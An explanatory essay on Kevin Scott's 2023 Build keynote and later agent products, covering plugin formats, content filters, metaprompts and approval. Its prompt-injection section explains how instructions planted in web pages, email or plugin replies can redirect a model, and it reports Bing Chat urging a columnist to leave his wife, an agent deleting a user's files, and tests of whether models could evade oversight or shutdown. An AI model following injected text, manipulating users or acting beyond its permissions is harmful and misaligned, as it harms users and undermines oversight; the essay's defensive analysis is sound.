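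In October 2025, OpenAI launched apps inside ChatGPT and a software kit for building them. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) describes interactive interfaces that appear within the conversation. By April 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot had gained similar apps based on MCP, as Connell (2026) noted in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents What's New*. With these interfaces, both companies partly conceded Rickard's objection, since users can still ask in words but no longer have to do everything that way.

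In July 2026 OpenAI renamed its app directory the Plugin Directory, so "plugin" is now a current term with a new meaning:

| Period in ChatGPT | Name | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | Plugin | A manifest and an OpenAPI description |
| November 2023 to December 2026, for most remaining users | GPT with actions | Instructions, optional files and a connection to an API |
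| From October 2025 | App | An MCP server, with an optional interface |
| From July 2026 | Plugin | Apps, written instructions called skills, or both |

OpenAI plans to retire most GPTs on 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Some organisations have until February 2027.

### Three claims, three outcomes

The keynote's case for plugins combined three claims. One of them, that models need tools, was right, and there was already evidence for it in 2023. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison agreed with Altman that demand for plugins was weak. He used ChatGPT's browsing and code-running tools every day, but no plugin from an outside developer had become a habit.

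This is awkward for the developers Brockman was addressing, because OpenAI supplied both tools Willison used. ChatGPT now has browsing, data analysis and PDF handling built in. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI made many developers' products useless when it added PDF analysis in 2023. Outside developers are in a stronger position when they control something ChatGPT can't reproduce, such as a company's customer records or a travel agency's bookings.

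The claim that one format should serve many assistants was also right. The 2023 version was less ambitious than it sounded, because all five assistants came from Microsoft and OpenAI and relied on OpenAI's models. MCP works with assistants from competing companies. Timms, a co-founder of the email software company Drag, wrote that a single MCP server gives both ChatGPT and Claude the same 47 tools for a shared inbox. Timms has a product to sell, but the example is the kind of reuse Brockman described.

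The common format lets developers write the connection once, but they still have to package it for each company. Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins* explains that a developer can leave an MCP server unchanged and wrap it in an OpenAI plugin. Microsoft has its own agent format and store.

Microsoft implied the third claim, that this particular format would last, by asking developers to build on it. That claim was wrong, though parts of the format survived. Microsoft's API plugins still combine a manifest with an OpenAPI description, and its declarative agents supported only APIs described this way until a preview added support for MCP servers, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents Now Support MCP Servers*.

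GPTs, which replaced plugins in ChatGPT, are about to be discontinued too. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice and turned a plugin into a GPT in 2024 could reuse much of the original setup. They now face a second move in under three years. OpenAI's new migration process carries over a GPT's instructions, but the software vendor Pickaxe warns that developers must separately rebuild custom actions, which connect the GPT to outside services.

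## Safety measures and the developer's responsibility

Once a copilot can post, book or pay for something, its mistakes have consequences outside the chat window, but Scott discussed safety as a separate topic only briefly, just before his closing anecdote. "We think about it at every step of the process," he said, according to ITPro Today, and he promised developers "some amazing tools" for building responsible applications. According to Video Highlight's outline, he then praised Sarah Bird's team and mentioned marks for AI-generated content. He had mentioned filters, safety instructions and user approval earlier, when he described the stack and gave his demonstration.

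### Who has to restrain the model

Scott compared foundation models to a bucket of unrestrained capability, then told developers, "You're the one who oftentimes has to restrain it to your particular domain." This falls to developers because Microsoft can screen a hosted model for content that almost nobody wants, but it can't know that one company's contracts copilot should refuse to give medical advice.

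Scott had explained this division more fully the week before in *Going Full Send on AI*, an episode of the No Priors podcast. He said Microsoft releases its largest models only with a layer of safety measures on top, then adds more for each application and deployment. He wanted everybody, including startups and open-source developers, to ask whether they were doing their part.

Two days after the keynote, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applied the same idea to the law in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), arguing that existing law should govern what applications do. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages still may not discriminate by race or gender, and it can't excuse itself by telling the judge that a machine made the decision. Smith added that in many cases people can judge how a system will affect particular groups only from the finished application. Every organisation that uses AI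 would therefore have to master the technology and learn to evaluate how it affects the organisation's legal duties.

These responsibilities are hard for a small developer to meet. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, who had completed roughly 600 special reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. A startup with three employees has to obey the same lending laws without any of those specialists. Smith promised to share Microsoft's expertise with customers and suggested a US government office whose guidance could include material for small and medium-sized organisations. Microsoft also built filters into its Azure OpenAI service, which handle some of the safety work for developers.

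Developers who choose other models get less of this help. Scott told No Priors that safety was his "biggest question mark" about open-source AI, and he hoped the community would build some of the missing protections. His own demonstration ran two open models on a PC, so anyone who copied it would have to supply the filters for those steps. The division of labour is still reasonable, because developers know their application's purpose best. But it also benefits Microsoft, because the developer's share of the work is much easier on Azure.

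### Filters, scores and labels

The orchestration layer screens prompts and stops those that are likely to produce a bad response. It then screens the model's responses and stops the bad ones. Scott said a request sometimes goes to the model and back several times before the user gets an answer.

Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety as a preview that day. Bird demonstrated it during the keynotes, according to *Microsoft Build 2023 Keynote Day 1*, a blog post by Giard, who attended. Its models flag inappropriate text and images and give each a severity score, which helps human moderators decide what to deal with first. Microsoft already used it in GitHub Copilot and as part of Bing's safety system. Customers could also use it on software without generative AI, such as an online community or a game.

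In Bird's example from a game chat, the service rates the phrase "run over the hill and attack" as medium violence. If the developer has set the filter to block medium severity, it blocks the message, although the player is only suggesting a tactic. The developer can fix this by allowing medium severity, but then the filter will also allow a real threat from one player to another if the service gives it the same score. To separate messages with equal scores, the developer needs a model that takes more of the context into account, or a moderator.

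These filters also look for offensive content, so they can miss false statements that are not offensive. For example, a violence filter would not block a polite post by the podcast copilot about the wrong guest. Smith described another check that measures how far the sources given to a model support its output, and said Microsoft was releasing its first metrics for problems specific to generative AI that week. Output based on an expired contract could still get a perfect score on such a measure, because it does not test whether the source is current.

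The marks Scott mentioned are for people who later come across an image and may not know who made it. Microsoft announced that Designer and Bing Image Creator, two of its image-generating products, would attach signed data about an image's origin. In such schemes, the generator uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file and the statement of its origin. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file or the statement.

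A valid signature is good evidence of where an image came from, but viewers can infer very little from a missing one, because screenshots do not preserve the data and many image generators never add any. According to Video Highlight, Scott also mentioned watermarking, which marks the image itself and so can survive some copying. Microsoft named only two of its own products in its announcement, so it did not promise signatures to developers who called DALL-E 2 through Azure, the method used in Scott's demonstration.

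### Bing Chat and the metaprompt

Safety instructions in the metaprompt are the quickest safeguard to change, because a developer only has to edit text. Microsoft had recently needed to change Bing Chat quickly. In February 2023, days after its launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions.

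Mike Volpi, a venture capitalist and friend of Scott's, spoke to him shortly after the column appeared. Volpi told Albergotti that Scott's reaction was, "ok, bad. We can fix it in a week." By May, according to the same profile, Scott was thinking less about making models bigger and more about controlling them, including with layers of metaprompts to prevent users from provoking Bing Chat into erratic behavior again.

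On the day of the keynote, The Verge published a *Decoder* podcast interview with Scott, headlined "Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks Sydney Might Make a Comeback". A comeback is plausible if part of a chatbot's personality comes from its instructions, because the company can then tone it down for most people and bring back a milder version for those who liked it.

A metaprompt is easy to change, but nothing forces the model to obey it. Its instructions are one piece of text among several in the prompt, and a long conversation or an insistent user can outweigh them. A copilot told never to delete files will probably comply, but if the developer's code gives it no tool for deleting files, it can't delete any. Metaprompts are fine for setting a tone or keeping to a topic, but developers should use code for limits whose failure would do serious harm.

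### Prompt injection

Text from people other than the user also reaches the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows them. The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any added documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach a model to respect the labels, but the model still has to work out which sentences to act on.

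Grounding makes a copilot more exposed to attack because it adds text from other sources to the prompt. A copilot that answers only from a company's handbook takes in text that the company wrote, but if it also searches email and the web, strangers can write part of its prompt. Plugins add to the problem because their replies are another source of outside text. They can also act, so a successful attack can change a record or send a message instead of just producing a strange answer. Albergotti reported that Scott was working on safeguards against hackers who might inject malware into plugins and copilots, so he knew that plugins were a target, although Video Highlight's outline of the talk doesn't mention the problem.

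Scott's answer to safety problems in general was to use several layers. Suppose that an attack has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three safeguards. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. That is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on independence. If all three safeguards are language models with similar training, wording that misleads one may mislead the others, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. Attackers can also try again. With a one in a thousand chance each time, the probability of at least one success in a thousand separate attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

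For this reason it helps to combine safeguards that work in different ways, such as a filter, a limit in the code and a person. In Microsoft's policy proposal, Smith suggested something similar for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. The developer's application would have a "safety brake" that could shut the system down, and the data centre would have a separate one "in the event that application-level measures fail".

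### From Scott's click to Dots

In the demonstration, Scott was the reviewer. He stressed that he reads a post before clicking "Yes" because it will go to a large audience. A person can catch errors that automatic checks miss if the screen shows the relevant information and the person reads it. Someone who knew nothing about the guest might easily approve the wrong biography.

AI agents now do far more work before requesting approval. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which it says can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's account of a Dot that noticed an early tester had forgotten to invoice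 a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. When a Dot looks for such opportunities in the background, it uses read-only tools, so it can't send or buy anything at that stage, though what it reads can still influence what it proposes.

In November OpenAI added a digital wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the check applies to every purchase. The wallet also replaces the card details with a payment token. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, but it also asks before sending an email or buying something,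 according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

Much more capable products still require the approval that Scott gave with a click, but it now covers a smaller part of the work. Scott approved the result of a fixed series of steps, while the user of a Dot approves a purchase after the agent has decided where to look and which offers to leave out. A fingerprint proves that the right person agreed to pay, but not that they checked the alternatives. People who get frequent requests may also start to approve them without reading.

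Companies also have to decide which actions need approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta employee Summer Yue reported that an agent running on OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. A rule that requires approval only for emails and purchases would not prevent an agent from deleting files.

Steele reported that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Scott doubts that they will delegate everything. Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* reports that, in a talk in San Francisco in June 2026, he called autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream" because people would always oversee these systems. This fits his 2023 statement to No Priors that Microsoft was less interested in fully autonomous systems than in tools that assist people. His claim is less reliable as a forecast,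 because people could go from reading every post to glancing at a monthly summary and still count as overseeing the system.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

In the keynote, Scott seems not to have discussed regulation, the use of AI to cause a catastrophe, or people losing control of AI systems. Video Highlight's outline doesn't list these subjects, and ITPro Today's report doesn't quote him on them. He did address them elsewhere that month.

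"You absolutely need regulation," Scott told Albergotti, and he pointed out that some already existed. A healthcare copilot, for example, would have to comply with privacy and drug rules. On No Priors he compared AI to electricity, where rules keep power stations safe and prevent wiring from causing house fires. He told developers not to treat regulation as a nuisance, since nobody tries to regulate frivolous things, and he wanted the industry to agree on sensible measures before any law was passed.

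Smith's paper had more detail. It proposed different rules for different layers of the technology, much as Scott had divided the copilot into layers:

| Layer | What Smith proposed |
|---|---|
| Applications | Enforce existing laws, with more AI expertise in the agencies and courts |
| The most capable models | A new regulator, safety tests before release, and licences to develop and deploy them |
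| Data centres that run those models | Licences that depend on security, with duties to know the customer in sensitive cases |

Developers would also have to notify the regulator before large training runs. Smith was endorsing a call for licensing that Altman had made to the US Congress the week before. Microsoft and OpenAI could afford to meet such requirements more easily than a newcomer could, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of their support. However, Smith wrote that the rules should not apply to most models and that a licensed data centre would not have to belong to a large cloud company.

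Smith also considered whether an AI system might work around its own safety brakes. He relied on tests by the Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, which had found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not yet evade human oversight or make themselves hard to shut down. The tests covered only models from early 2023, and Smith accepted that the research had to continue.

Scott and Smith differed somewhat in how far they trusted the industry. Scott told No Priors that, as a citizen of the world, he was not worried that Microsoft's main competitors would do something unsafe. Smith credited the leading American developers for their standards but wrote that society should not leave such matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

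On 30 May, a week after the keynote, Scott signed a statement much starker than anything known from his talk. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him with his Microsoft title, along with Altman, Gates and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) also names him as a signatory. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

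The omission can be fairly defended on the grounds that Scott was teaching developers to build applications, and someone writing a contracts copilot can do little about extinction. Smith's scheme makes the companies that train the largest models and run the data centres responsible for the gravest risks. But these developers were about to connect those models to email, payments and company records, and would decide which actions a copilot could take without human approval. Scott could have spent a minute explaining why that decision mattered to him beyond the risk of an embarrassing LinkedIn post.
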